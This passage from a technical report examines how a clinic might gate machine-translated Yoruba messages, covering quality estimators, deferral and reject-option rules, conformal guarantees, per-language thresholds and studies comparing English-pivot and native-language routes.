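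The task is easier than a gate's in one respect, because the wrong candidates were translations of other sentences and none was a near-copy of the right one with a single word changed. The test is therefore no evidence that an embedding model would catch a lost negation.

### Scores that depend on the batch

Surprisingly, Qwen3-4B did better than the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It was a newer version, but Ibrahim and colleagues had also given it 32 translations to score in each prompt, while the larger models received 16 and 8. When they reduced the batch to four, or used a simpler prompt with one translation at a time, Qwen3-4B lost its advantage. They suggest that a larger batch shows the model translations of different quality, which helps it use the scoring scale consistently.

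Clinic messages arrive one at a time, so a gate would normally score them individually, which worked worse than scoring them in batches. Waiting for a batch of 32 would delay urgent messages, and a message's score could depend on which others arrived with it. A more practical option would be to include the same example translations in every prompt, along with the new message. The clinic would have to test this itself, because the benchmark results came from ordinary batches.

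### The WMT26 test of error-free translations

WMT (2026) should provide more suitable evidence through its new task of labelling translations as error-free or faulty. WMT also added Northern Sámi, Ladin, Ligurian, Kazakh, Armenian and Belarusian this year. Searches up to early October 2026 found no results from the task, and the conference is on 28 and 29 October.

The organisers' main measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, combines true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), where "positive" means that an estimator labels a translation error-free:

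MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect set of labels scores 1, and labels unrelated to the truth score about 0.

For a gate, however, two similar coefficients can conceal very different behaviour. Here are two invented estimators for the same 1,000 translations, of which only 100 are error-free:

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Translations accepted | 120 | 32 |
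| Faulty translations among them | 60 | 2 |
| Error-free translations diverted | 40 | 70 |
| MCC | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Estimator A would let through 30 times as many faulty translations as Estimator B. The clinic would almost certainly prefer B for messages about sick babies, even though B leaves far more work for the fallback. WMT also plans to report precision and recall. Precision will be more useful for a gate because it is the share of accepted translations that were free of errors.

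Because WMT also enters scorers from its other tasks by default, the results should show whether the reversal for Bhojpuri was peculiar to that language. If estimators that rank rival translations well are again poor at labelling single ones, developers will have good reason to stop choosing estimators by segment-level agreement.

The data will limit what the results can show. Raters will see fewer translations from the weaker systems as the evaluation proceeds, so the worst translations, which are the most important for a gate to catch, will be under-represented. The translation tasks also include instructions, and a translation that ignores them counts as faulty even if its meaning is correct. The data has no translations into English, so a gate on incoming messages will still need its own test.

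## Turning a score into a decision

Once the clinic has a score that says something about its Yoruba messages, it still has to decide which messages to divert. A gate should divert a message when the expected loss from handling it in English is greater than the expected loss from the fallback plus the cost of diverting:

divert if expected loss (pivot) > expected loss (fallback) + cost of diverting

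If every mistake is equally serious, the expected loss is just the probability of a mistake, and the clinic can measure the penalty for diverting a message in mistakes. A penalty of 0.02 means that it would divert up to 50 messages to prevent one mistake. Suppose the pivot has a 22% chance of misclassifying a message. If the fallback is wrong 15% of the time, the clinic should divert, because 0.22 is more than 0.15 + 0.02. With the same translation and score but a fallback that is wrong 21% of the time, it should keep the pivot, because 0.22 is less than 0.21 + 0.02.

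Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a rule of this form is optimal for a cascade, in which a model that uses more compute can take over from one that uses less.

For a clinic, missing an urgent message is worse than marking a routine one urgent. Suppose the first mistake counts as a loss of 20 and the second as a loss of 1. A 4% chance that a message marked routine is really urgent then gives an expected loss of 0.8, while a 30% chance that a message marked urgent is really routine gives only 0.3. The gate should therefore run after the English classifier and apply a stricter threshold to messages marked routine.

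The rule is closely related to the reject option, which Chow analysed in 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents a version in which a classifier can refuse to answer for a fixed penalty c, and should do so when its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2 times the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary with the input, which suits a clinic where diverting a message is much harder at three in the morning than at noon.

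Chow's rule needs only the classifier's own probabilities. A gate also needs an estimate of how likely the fallback is to be wrong about the same message, but most gates put a threshold on the translation score alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this shortcut does no harm if the fallback is equally reliable on every message. It can fail if the fallback handles only some messages well, if some messages are too ambiguous for either route to classify reliably, or if the messages differ from those used to develop the system. Badly misspelled Yoruba, for instance, might cause errors in both the translator and a native-language classifier, so diverting it would gain nothing. One remedy is to run both routes on labelled messages and train a small model to predict how much better the fallback will do.

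### The same gate in two languages

In this invented example, a gate reduces errors in Language A but increases them in Language B. In both languages, the English classifier misclassifies 50% of badly translated messages and 10% of well translated ones. In Language A, 20% of translations are bad. The gate catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the good ones, and the fallback is wrong 25% of the time. In Language B, 40% of translations are bad. The gate catches 45% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the good ones, and the fallback is wrong 35% of the time.

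| Per 1,000 messages | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a gate | 180 | 260 |
| Bad translations diverted | 140 | 180 |
| Good translations diverted | 120 | 180 |
| Errors on accepted messages | 98 | 152 |
| Errors on diverted messages | 65 | 126 |
| Total errors with the gate | 163 | 278 |

The gate prevents 17 errors in Language A and adds 18 in Language B, where the translations are worse and a check seems more necessary.

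What matters is the share of flags that are true, meaning the share of diverted messages whose translation was really bad. Call it t. Let b be the pivot's error rate on bad translations, g its error rate on good ones, f the fallback's error rate and c the cost of diverting. Had the diverted messages stayed on the pivot, their error rate would have been t × b + (1 − t) × g. Diverting them is worthwhile if that is more than f + c, which gives

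t > (f + c − g) / (b − g)

If diverting has no cost, the break-even share is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 37.5% for Language A and (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 62.5% for Language B. In Language A, 140 of 260 flags (54%) are true, and in Language B, 180 of 360 (50%) are.

By the same formula, either a better fallback or a more accurate gate could make gating worthwhile for Language B. With half its flags true, the gate would break even if the fallback were wrong 30% of the time. With the existing fallback, a gate with Language A's catch and false-alarm rates would reduce total errors to about 241. If the fallback is wrong more often than the pivot is on bad translations, the break-even share is above 100% and no gate can help.

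Language A's gain is also fairly fragile. The gate diverts 260 messages to prevent 17 errors, or about 15 messages per error. The gain disappears if diverting a message is more than about 0.065 times as bad as an error.

The threshold can also be too strict even when the average is 54%. Translations might be bad for 80% of the messages with the lowest scores but only 25% of those just below the threshold, in which case the clinic should stop diverting the second group. If the score were an accurate probability that the translation is bad, the right threshold for Language A would be 37.5%.

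### Risk and coverage

Systems that answer some inputs and abstain on others perform selective prediction. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes them by their coverage, the share of inputs they answer, and their selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. Moving the score threshold changes both, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. With a good score, risk falls steeply as coverage falls, because the system drops its worst answers first.

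In Language A, the gate reduces coverage from 100% to 74% and selective risk from 18% to 13.2%. In Language B, it reduces coverage to 64% and selective risk from 26% to 23.75%. Language B's gate therefore looks useful on the curve even though it increases the total number of errors, because selective risk leaves out everything that happens to diverted messages. For a system with a fallback, the clinic should plot total error instead:

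total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × fallback error

Jitkrittum and colleagues use a plot of this kind, which they call a deferral curve.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A system can assign a penalty to each rejection, as in Chow's rule. It can set a maximum risk and answer as many inputs as possible, or it can set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. The third suits a clinic whose nurses can read only a limited number of messages a day.

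A single curve can hide large differences between groups of users. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the systems abstained more. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with groups defined by the correct label and the presence of negation words, abstaining on half the data raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell because the model was often most confident in its wrong answers for that group.

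None of these tasks involved translation, but a gate that serves several languages could easily behave the same way if the translator makes fluent, confident mistakes in its weakest language. Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely went away with models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. For the clinic, this suggests paying for a better translator for the weakest language before paying for a more elaborate gate.

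### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a good curve for Yoruba doesn't show that a threshold chosen on Hausa will work for Yoruba. A shared threshold also needs calibration, which means that the same score has the same meaning in each language. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses COMETKiwi to choose between two translators but warns that the metric's absolute scores have no meaning on their own.

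Lower scores in a low-resource language could mean that the translations are worse or that the estimator is biased. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) reports lower COMETKiwi scores for low-resource languages in the training data of a multilingual translation model, and suggests that both causes contributed. Separating them requires translations of known and equal quality in several languages.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) provides these for translation from English into nine languages, including Lao and Sinhala. The researchers took 102 professionally translated sentences and had GPT-4o insert major errors, such as an omission or an untranslated phrase. Native speakers removed unsuitable errors, and the researchers combined the rest into translations with zero to five errors each. Under MQM, a translation with two major errors gets the same score in any language, so an unbiased estimator should give such translations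 similar scores across languages.

The table shows how much the average scores varied between languages, as a standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Estimator | One error | Three errors | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi, 2022 version | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| COMETKiwi, 2023 version | 6.1% | 11.2% | 18.9% |
| MetricX-23 without a reference | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.4% |

The older COMETKiwi looks by far the most consistent, but these percentages are hard to compare between estimators. If one more major error lowers a score by only 3%, a 2.4% difference between languages can hide most of that drop. The newer COMETKiwi has a more obvious problem for a gate, since its scores vary most between languages for the worst translations.

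### Thresholds for each direction

The simplest approach is to set a separate threshold for each translation direction, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose. This works well if the clinic has a set of rated translations for every direction. Otherwise, the clinic can try to put the scores on a common scale.

*XQ-MEval* does this by subtracting the direction's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation:

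z = (score − mean for the direction) / standard deviation for the direction

Across all nine languages, the rank correlation between individual scores and the number of errors rose only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45 for the older COMETKiwi, from 0.38 to 0.40 for the newer one and from 0.32 to 0.34 for MetricX. Putting languages on the same scale can't fix an estimator's poor ranking of translations within each language.

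Rank normalisation replaces each score with its percentile among earlier translations in the same direction. A gate could then divert the lowest 26% in every language. The method needs no ratings and is unaffected if the estimator scores every Yoruba translation too low by the same amount.

But it matters which translations set the scale. In *XQ-MEval*, every language has the same mix of good and bad translations, so normalising removes only the estimator's bias. Normalising on the clinic's own messages would also remove real differences in quality between languages. Diverting the lowest 26% in Languages A and B would treat the two languages as equally well translated. Even with a perfect ranking, for every 1,000 translations in each language, the gate would divert 60 good ones in Language A and let through 140 bad ones in Language B. The clinic would do better to calculate the mean and standard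 deviation from the same set of professionally translated sentences in every language, with the same number of planted errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses rated examples to attach a guaranteed range to a score. The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with an estimator's predicted score for each translation and some measure of its uncertainty. The clinic then collects n translations with human ratings and calculates how far off each prediction was:

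nonconformity = |human score − predicted score| / uncertainty

For a 90% target and 1,000 ratings, it sorts these values and takes the 901st smallest, called q. The range for a new translation is

predicted score ± q × uncertainty

The probability that the new translation's human score falls inside its range is at least 90%, and at most about 90.1% if there are no ties. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor estimator, though a poor estimator produces wide ranges.

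The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the rated translations and the new one is equally likely. Messages drawn at random from the same stream meet this condition. The guarantee does not carry over from rated news sentences to clinic messages, or from ratings for other languages to Yoruba. Replacing the translator also breaks the assumption, so the clinic would have to collect new ratings after an update.

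Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested conformal prediction on COMET, using human ratings from 2020 for 16 translation directions, nine of them into English. Ranges from standard uncertainty methods were meant to contain the human score 90% of the time, but did so only 24% of the time with dropout and 29% with an ensemble of five models. Conformal prediction raised these figures to 90% and 91%.

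However, the ranges were very wide, averaging between 2.3 and 3.1 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the method. If a gate accepted only translations whose whole range was above average, an estimator would typically have to score a translation more than one standard deviation above average for it to pass. COMET also used a human reference translation, so a reference-free estimator would probably need even wider ranges.

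The 90% is also an average over all directions. The table shows some results for quantile regression, which predicts the top and bottom of the range directly.

| Direction | One q for all directions | A separate q for each direction |
|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| English–Tamil | 97.0% | 90.3% |
| German–English | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Pashto–English | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Tamil–English | 79.3% | 88.4% |

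With one shared q, coverage was below 90% in every direction into English and above 90% in every direction out of English. A clinic that used the shared q when translating into English would therefore underestimate the uncertainty of its scores in the direction that matters most to it. Calculating q separately for each direction brought coverage to between 88% and 92% in every direction for all the methods tested, so uneven coverage between languages can be fixed with enough ratings in each.

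Uneven coverage between good and bad translations is much harder to fix. Among translations that human raters placed at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, fewer than half had a human score inside the range when dropout was the uncertainty method. Zerva and Martins tried calculating q separately for different levels of quality. This helped, but coverage of the worst translations stayed far below 90%. This is probably because, as they also suggest, the human score of a new translation is unknown, so the method has to use the predicted score to choose q. A terrible translation with a high predicted score, which is the kind of false accept a gate is supposed to prevent, therefore gets the q meant for good translations.

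*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) used a related method on six language pairs. Its ranges were narrower than those of a simple baseline and had better coverage, but the method also depended on exchangeability.

### Guarantees about accepted translations

Even if a range contains the human score 90% of the time, the clinic still doesn't know how many of the translations it accepts are bad. Newer methods address this more directly, and their guarantees differ in an important way.

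One kind limits the joint risk, which is the probability that a message is both accepted and wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this for a system that translates English into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time. Applied to the clinic's gate, the method, called conformal risk control, chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies

(bad translations accepted among the n rated ones + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

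With 200 rated messages and a target of 5%, the threshold can let through at most nine bad translations. With 50 rated messages and a target of 1%, even accepting no bad translations gives 1/51, or about 2%, so the gate has to reject everything.

A joint risk of 5% can still leave the clinic with bad results, because it allows the gate to accept 50 bad translations per 1,000 messages. If the gate accepts 900 messages, about 6% of those could be bad, but if it accepts only 100, half could be. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aim to control the error rate among accepted answers, which is what a user who receives an answer would care about.

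*Conformal Alignment* (2024) comes close to this for outputs that arrive in batches. It compares each new output's score with the scores of rated outputs, turns the comparison into a p-value, and uses a standard statistical procedure to select outputs while keeping the expected share of bad ones among those selected below a target. But if the clinic applied it to one message at a time, the expected share would equal the joint risk, because a selected batch of one is either entirely good or entirely bad. The clinic would have to hold messages until it had a batch to get the stronger guarantee.

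No method can meet a strict target without diverting many messages when the translator is poor. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of language models that write database queries, cites a proof by Kotte that if a share μ of outputs is wrong and the target is α, any method that makes no assumptions about the data has to reject at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the inputs. For a target of 5%, this is about 16% in Language A and 37% in Language B. Even a perfect gate would have to divert that many, and the gates in the example would have to divert far more.

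The same study examines what happens when a lenient test decides which answers count as correct. The guarantee covers only what the calibration labels measure. If the clinic had an English speaker rate the translations without reading the Yoruba, the method would guarantee only that most accepted messages sound reasonable. "She has been feeding since last night" could pass that test even if it mistranslated the Yoruba.

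The clinic could calibrate on the final decision instead of on translation ratings. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give each input a set of plausible labels. For the clinic, the set would contain "urgent", "routine", both or neither, and the gate would accept the message only if the set contained exactly one label. A nurse can usually label a Yoruba message urgent or routine faster than she can rate its translation, and calibrating on her labels accounts for every error on the route, including the English classifier's.

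### How many ratings a threshold needs

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of ratings that the clinic might have collected, and the set it actually has may be unlucky. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the approximate variance of the resulting coverage:

variance = α × (1 − α) / (n + 2)

where 1 − α is the target. For a target of 90%, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point with 1,000 ratings and about three points with 100. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that with 1,000 ratings, coverage will be between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) accordingly recommends about 1,000 for most purposes. With 100, coverage varies so much that, according to *Reliable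 Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the standard guarantee is no longer a useful indication of what a user will get.

A thousand ratings per direction is a lot for a clinic that serves several low-resource languages. Checking whether a gate is worth having takes fewer ratings, because the break-even test depends only on flagged messages. If the clinic fixed a threshold in advance and ran it on 200 messages in Language A, it would expect about 52 flags, and a bilingual speaker would need to rate only those messages. A true share of 54% would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 67%, just above the break-even share of 37.5%. In Language B, 72 flags would give an interval of about 38% to 62%, just below the break-even share of 62.5%. With half as many messages, both intervals would include the break-even share. These figures assume the clinic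 already knows the error rates of both routes, and estimating those rates also requires labelled messages.

The clinic has to rate a random sample of accepted messages, not only flagged ones, to estimate how many bad translations the gate lets through. If a speaker checks 300 of them and finds no bad translations, the clinic can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted messages are badly translated. Finding none in 30 would only rule out a share above about 10% with the same confidence.

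Some projects have used much less data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, set its threshold using 20 translations each in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Native speakers compared the scores with their own judgments and settled on 70%, which the researchers then applied to other languages, such as Ewe and Zulu. They acknowledge that this assumes a score means the same thing in every language. Twenty translations are also very few even for a language that was tested, such as Yoruba. If a speaker had approved all 20, the true share of bad translations could still plausibly have been as high as 14%.

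*M3Kang* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of maths problems, set a threshold for round-trip translation without human ratings. For texts with reference translations, the researchers found that a translation's chrF++ score against the reference was typically about 0.8 times its best round-trip score. They chose 0.5 as the minimum score against a reference, which they admit was arbitrary, and divided it by 0.8 to get a round-trip threshold of 0.625. The clinic could do the same with FLORES-200, but the threshold would measure similarity of wording, so it could miss a lost negation, which barely changes the wording.

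Without any ratings, the clinic can still test its estimator on professional translations and planted errors, and use percentiles to control how many messages the nurses receive. But it can't calculate what share of its flags are correct, so it can't tell whether its gate resembles Language A's or Language B's. Until it has that evidence, it could run the gate without acting on the results and collect its first ratings on the messages the gate would have diverted.

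## Translation quality and success at the task

Diverting low-scoring translations makes sense only if the English model tends to fail on them, and often the model succeeds because it needs only a few of the words. Suppose the clinic also sorts messages by topic, and a father asks in Yoruba when his son's second measles injection is due. "Second needle of measles for son of me is which day?" is poor English, but a topic classifier will probably still send it to the vaccination nurse. "When is my son's second appointment?" is fluent but leaves out the measles injection, so it will probably go to the wrong desk.

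A translation can be good enough for one task but not for another. The translation "She has been feeding since last night" drops the negation that made the source message urgent, but a topic classifier would still correctly file it under feeding. An estimator that receives only the source and the translation gives the same score for both tasks.

### Predicting failures caused by translation

*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) tested how well translation scores predict failure at a task. It used three systems, each with a model trained on English and given text translated from other languages. One turned questions about flights into database queries, and another found the answer to a question in a paragraph. The third extracted details from conversations about bookings, such as the place and time the customer wanted.

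Every test item also existed in English, so the researchers could isolate failures caused by translation. They first ran the English model on the original English and kept only the items it got right. They then ran it on the same items translated into English from another language, such as Chinese. If the model now got an item wrong, they counted a breakdown.

To test each metric, they chose the score threshold that worked best on separate development data and used it to label each translation good or bad. The table shows how well these labels matched the breakdowns, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient.

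| Signal | Flight questions | Answers from a paragraph | Booking conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE-DA, no reference | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| COMET-QE-MQM, no reference | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.094 |
| UniTE-QE, no reference | 0.155 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Best metric with a human reference | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.262 |
| Best round-trip score | 0.225 | 0.085 | 0.193 |

Moghe and colleagues describe any coefficient below 0.3 as negligible, and none of the nine metrics reached 0.3. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 translations cause a breakdown and the gate diverts 200. Diverting at random would catch 40 of the breakdowns. A gate using an estimator with a coefficient of 0.211, the best in the table for an estimator that uses no reference, would catch about 74, and one using a metric with a coefficient of 0.032 would catch about 45.

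The researchers calculated round-trip scores using the user's own text as the reference. Most metrics did worse this way than the reference-free estimators. UniTE was the exception, and it produced the best round-trip score on two of the three tasks.

These results come from translation systems and quality estimators that are several generations old, and mostly from languages with plenty of text. But the likely cause of the weak results remains, because COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 were also trained on ratings of general quality and not on success at a task.

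### Errors that change the answer

Moghe and colleagues also examined 50 false accepts and 50 false rejects for each task, drawn from Chinese flight questions, Hindi paragraphs and Russian conversations. The scores came from COMET-DA, a version of COMET that uses a human reference translation.

One Chinese speaker asked for a United Airlines flight. The translation, "I need to book a flight from Cincinnati to New York City next Saturday", is good English but leaves out the airline. COMET-DA gave it 0.51, far above the threshold of −0.028. "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland" correctly translated another request but scored −0.1, so a gate at that threshold would have rejected it.

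Mistranslations caused 90% of the false accepts for flight questions and all of them for booking conversations. Names were a particular problem. Writing "Lester" for "Leicester" was enough to make the system record the wrong place, and COMET-DA often missed such errors. By contrast, 26% of the false rejects for booking conversations involved omissions, which often removed only pleasantries.

About half of the falsely rejected translations of flight questions and paragraphs, and 73% of those of conversations, contained no translation error. COMET-DA had often penalised them for using a synonym or paraphrase of the reference. Quality estimation doesn't compare a translation with a reference, so these percentages may not apply to a gate that uses it.

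Bad grammar made little difference to the flight and booking systems, but in the paragraph task, ungrammatical questions led to wrong answers, and fluency errors accounted for 20% of the false accepts. A clinic that plans to ignore fluency errors should first check that its own classifier works despite them.

The English model also failed on some good translations. The flight system could handle "nonstop" but not "direct", which means the same to most travellers. Such failures made up 25% of the errors annotated for flight questions, so the method for isolating translation failures was imperfect. A gate should still reject such translations, but no bilingual rater would spot the problem without running the classifier.

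The best threshold also changed with the task. For UniTE-QE, it averaged −0.24 for paragraphs and 0.11 for booking conversations, though the two averages cover different sets of languages. The clinic should therefore set separate thresholds for topic and urgency, even if both classifiers receive the same translation.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, gives newer evidence on how often a translation error changes the answer. The study used exam and maths questions that DeepL had translated from English into other EU languages. Eight language models answered each question in English and in translation, and four other models marked the translation errors. The analysis covered 4,993 answers to translated questions and controlled for whether the same model had answered the English version correctly.

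A translation with at least one marked error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which model marked the errors. The drop was smaller with xCOMET's marks, at 4.6 points, and its confidence interval just reached zero. xCOMET's marks also agreed less with professional translators' marks than GPT-5.2's did.

A single mistranslated word sometimes decided the answer. In a question about morality, the French translation turned "wrong" into "faux", which means factually false. A Danish translation changed a stopping distance into a stopping time, and a Slovenian one changed feet into metres without changing the numbers.

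Most marked errors made no difference to whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.2 found an error in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and these errors were associated with a 6.8-point drop in accuracy. A gate that sent every such translation to a fallback would divert 630 of every 1,000 questions. Even if the fallback did as well as an error-free translation, it would recover only about 43 correct answers, or one for every 15 questions diverted.

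This is only an association, since difficult questions may also be harder to translate. The models answered in the translated language, so the study measures how much translation errors matter in general, not how an English pivot performs.

### The pivot against the alternative

Even when a translation causes a wrong answer, diverting the message helps only if the fallback answers correctly, as the deferral rule requires. The clinic therefore needs to compare the English pivot and the fallback on the same messages.

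In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on Global-MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions with about 14,000 per language. DeepSeek-v3.1, a large language model, answered each question by two routes. In the native route, the instructions and reasoning were in the question's language. In the translated route, the model translated the question into English and then reasoned in English.

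The researchers also trained a selector, a set of small decision trees, to choose between the two answers. They trained it on a tenth of the questions, using only those that exactly one route had answered correctly. The last column shows how often at least one route was right, which is the score a perfect selector would get.

| Language | Native | Translated | Selector | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
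| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Indonesian | 85.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 72.8% |
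| Average | 72.5% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 87.5% |

(The average of 87.5% is calculated from the column. The paper gives 88.3%.)

The Yoruba row shows that a poor pivot can still be the right choice. The translated route was wrong on 38.4% of the questions, but the figures imply that the native route alone was right on only 11.2%, while the translated route alone was right on 33.8%, both were right on 27.8%, and both were wrong on 27.2%. A gate that diverted questions to the native route at random would lose about three correct answers for each one it gained.

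The selector gained 2.1 of the 11.2 points available in Yoruba. Much of the rest may be unattainable. The native route correctly answered 29% of the Yoruba questions that the translated route got wrong, and random guessing among four options would get 25%. No selector can reliably tell a lucky guess from a wrong one. The problem would be worse for a clinic using only two labels, because guessing would then be right half the time.

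The gain in Yoruba also looks fragile. On MMLU-ProX, a harder set of questions, the selector raised Yoruba accuracy only from 64.5% to 64.6%. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, it left Yoruba accuracy on Global-MMLU unchanged at 43.0%. Llama's native route scored 23.9% there, slightly below chance, so choosing it could add almost nothing.

Wu and colleagues also tested the selector on other kinds of questions and found small average gains with DeepSeek. With Llama, however, accuracy on Swahili questions about cause and effect fell from 89.0% with always translating to 85.8% with the selector. The Swahili test has only 500 questions, but the result is a reason to test a selector on each language and task before using it.

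### Choosing by language before choosing by message

A system could get part of the selector's benefit without a selector by choosing the higher-scoring route for each language and using it for every question in that language. Based on the published scores, this rule would average 81.8% for DeepSeek on Global-MMLU, so the selector's question-by-question choices add only about half a point.

The difference is clearer for Llama on MMLU-ProX, where the native route was better in most languages but much worse in Korean and Yoruba. Always translating scored 53.9%, and the selector scored 58.5%. Using a fixed route for each of the nine languages, whichever was better, would have averaged 57.3%, achieving about three quarters of the selector's improvement over always translating.

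The clinic should start with this comparison, because it needs only enough labelled messages to tell which route is better in Yoruba. If one route is far ahead, a gate has to find the few exceptions, and each false reject will send a message to a much weaker route.

Asking the model to choose a route worked slightly worse than always translating. Wu and colleagues prompted it to consider its confidence in the language, the difficulty of the question and whether translation would help. It scored 82.8%, compared with 84.0% for always translating. In Yoruba, the scores were 62.8% and 64.0%. These figures come from a separate comparison in which all the scores were somewhat higher. The paper attributes that comparison to Llama, but the results look much more like DeepSeek's.

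### Larger gains from worse translations

Wu and colleagues then measured the quality of each translation by comparing it with the original English question. The table shows their results for DeepSeek on Global-MMLU, with quality measured by chrF.

| Translations included | Native | Translated | Selector chose translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 53.2% | 67.3% | 83.5% |
| Worst 50% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
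| All | 72.5% | 81.7% | 75.2% |

Translation helped most on the worst-translated tenth of the questions, where the translated route led the native route by about 14 points, compared with 9 points overall. The paper presents its ten rows as separate quality levels, but they appear to be cumulative, because the last row equals the average for all questions. If so, and if each step adds the same number of questions, the translated route led by only about 5 points on the best-translated tenth, with a score of about 92% against about 88% for the native route.

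The selector also chose translation most often in the worst tenth. This pattern was much stronger for Llama, where the share fell from 76% in the worst tenth to under 30% in the best. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-ProX, where the selector with DeepSeek chose translation for 81.6% of the worst tenth and 81.2% of all questions.

This is a serious problem for a gate with one quality threshold for all languages. Even if such a gate had perfectly identified the tenth of questions with the worst translations, sending them to the native route would have lowered accuracy on them from 67.3% to 53.2%, a loss of 1.4 points over the whole test.

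Differences between languages mostly explain this. Many of the worst translations come from low-resource languages, where the native route is also weakest. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that the amount of text available in a language matters more than translation quality alone.

Their analysis doesn't show what happens within a single language, which is what a Yoruba gate depends on. The native route might still do better than the pivot on the worst Yoruba translations, or rare words and unclear phrasing might make the same questions hard for both routes. To find out, the clinic could sort its labelled Yoruba messages by estimator score and compare the two routes at each level. If the score is useful, the pivot's lead should shrink, and ideally reverse, as the score falls.

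The selector also did not check translations. It received no quality score, and its most important inputs measured how much the wording of the question, the response and the answer overlapped. For DeepSeek, the language and subject also mattered. The system compares two finished responses, so it has to generate both every time. That doubles the work, though for urgent medical messages the extra computing may be a smaller problem than a mistake.

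### Exam questions written in English

The test probably favours the pivot. Global-MMLU's questions were originally in English, so translating a Yoruba question into English partly recovers the original text. Moghe and colleagues warn that professional translations carry traces of the original language, which tend to make systems look better than they would on natural text. DeepSeek's training data may also have included some of the English questions. The pivot has neither advantage on a message that a Yoruba speaker wrote from scratch.

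The quality scores also require the original English question, which the clinic will not have, so the results don't show how a reference-free estimator would behave.

A more basic doubt is whether translation itself made the translated route better. In the native route, Google Translate had translated the instructions into each language. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the instructions in English while leaving the question in its own language, without asking for a translation. This scored 83.7% on average, compared with 84.0% with translation. In Yoruba, it scored 64.4%, compared with 64.0% with translation and 45.2% for the fully native route.

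Most of the apparent benefit of translating may therefore come from English instructions or from reasoning in English. The Korean results also suggest this. The native route scored only 36.7%, but English instructions with untranslated Korean questions scored 86.6%, the same as with translation. The researchers attribute the low native score to very little Korean in the training data, but a problem with the Korean instructions or with extracting the answers seems more likely. Without Korean, the average advantage of translation in the main results falls from 9.2 points to 4.9.

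The clinic should therefore not rule out working on the original message just because a fully Yoruba prompt gives a weak result. It should also test the Yoruba message with English instructions, which removes the separate translation step that lost the negation.

### A smaller gap in Kazakh and Mongolian

How much the pivot helps also depends on how well the model already handles the language. In Beibitkhan's study, the five English-first models scored 88.2% when they answered Kazakh questions directly and 92.2% on the same questions in English. A pivot could therefore gain them only about four points, which translation errors could easily cancel out. The two models with a lot of Chinese training data scored 79.2% when answering the Kazakh questions directly, so they had more room to improve.

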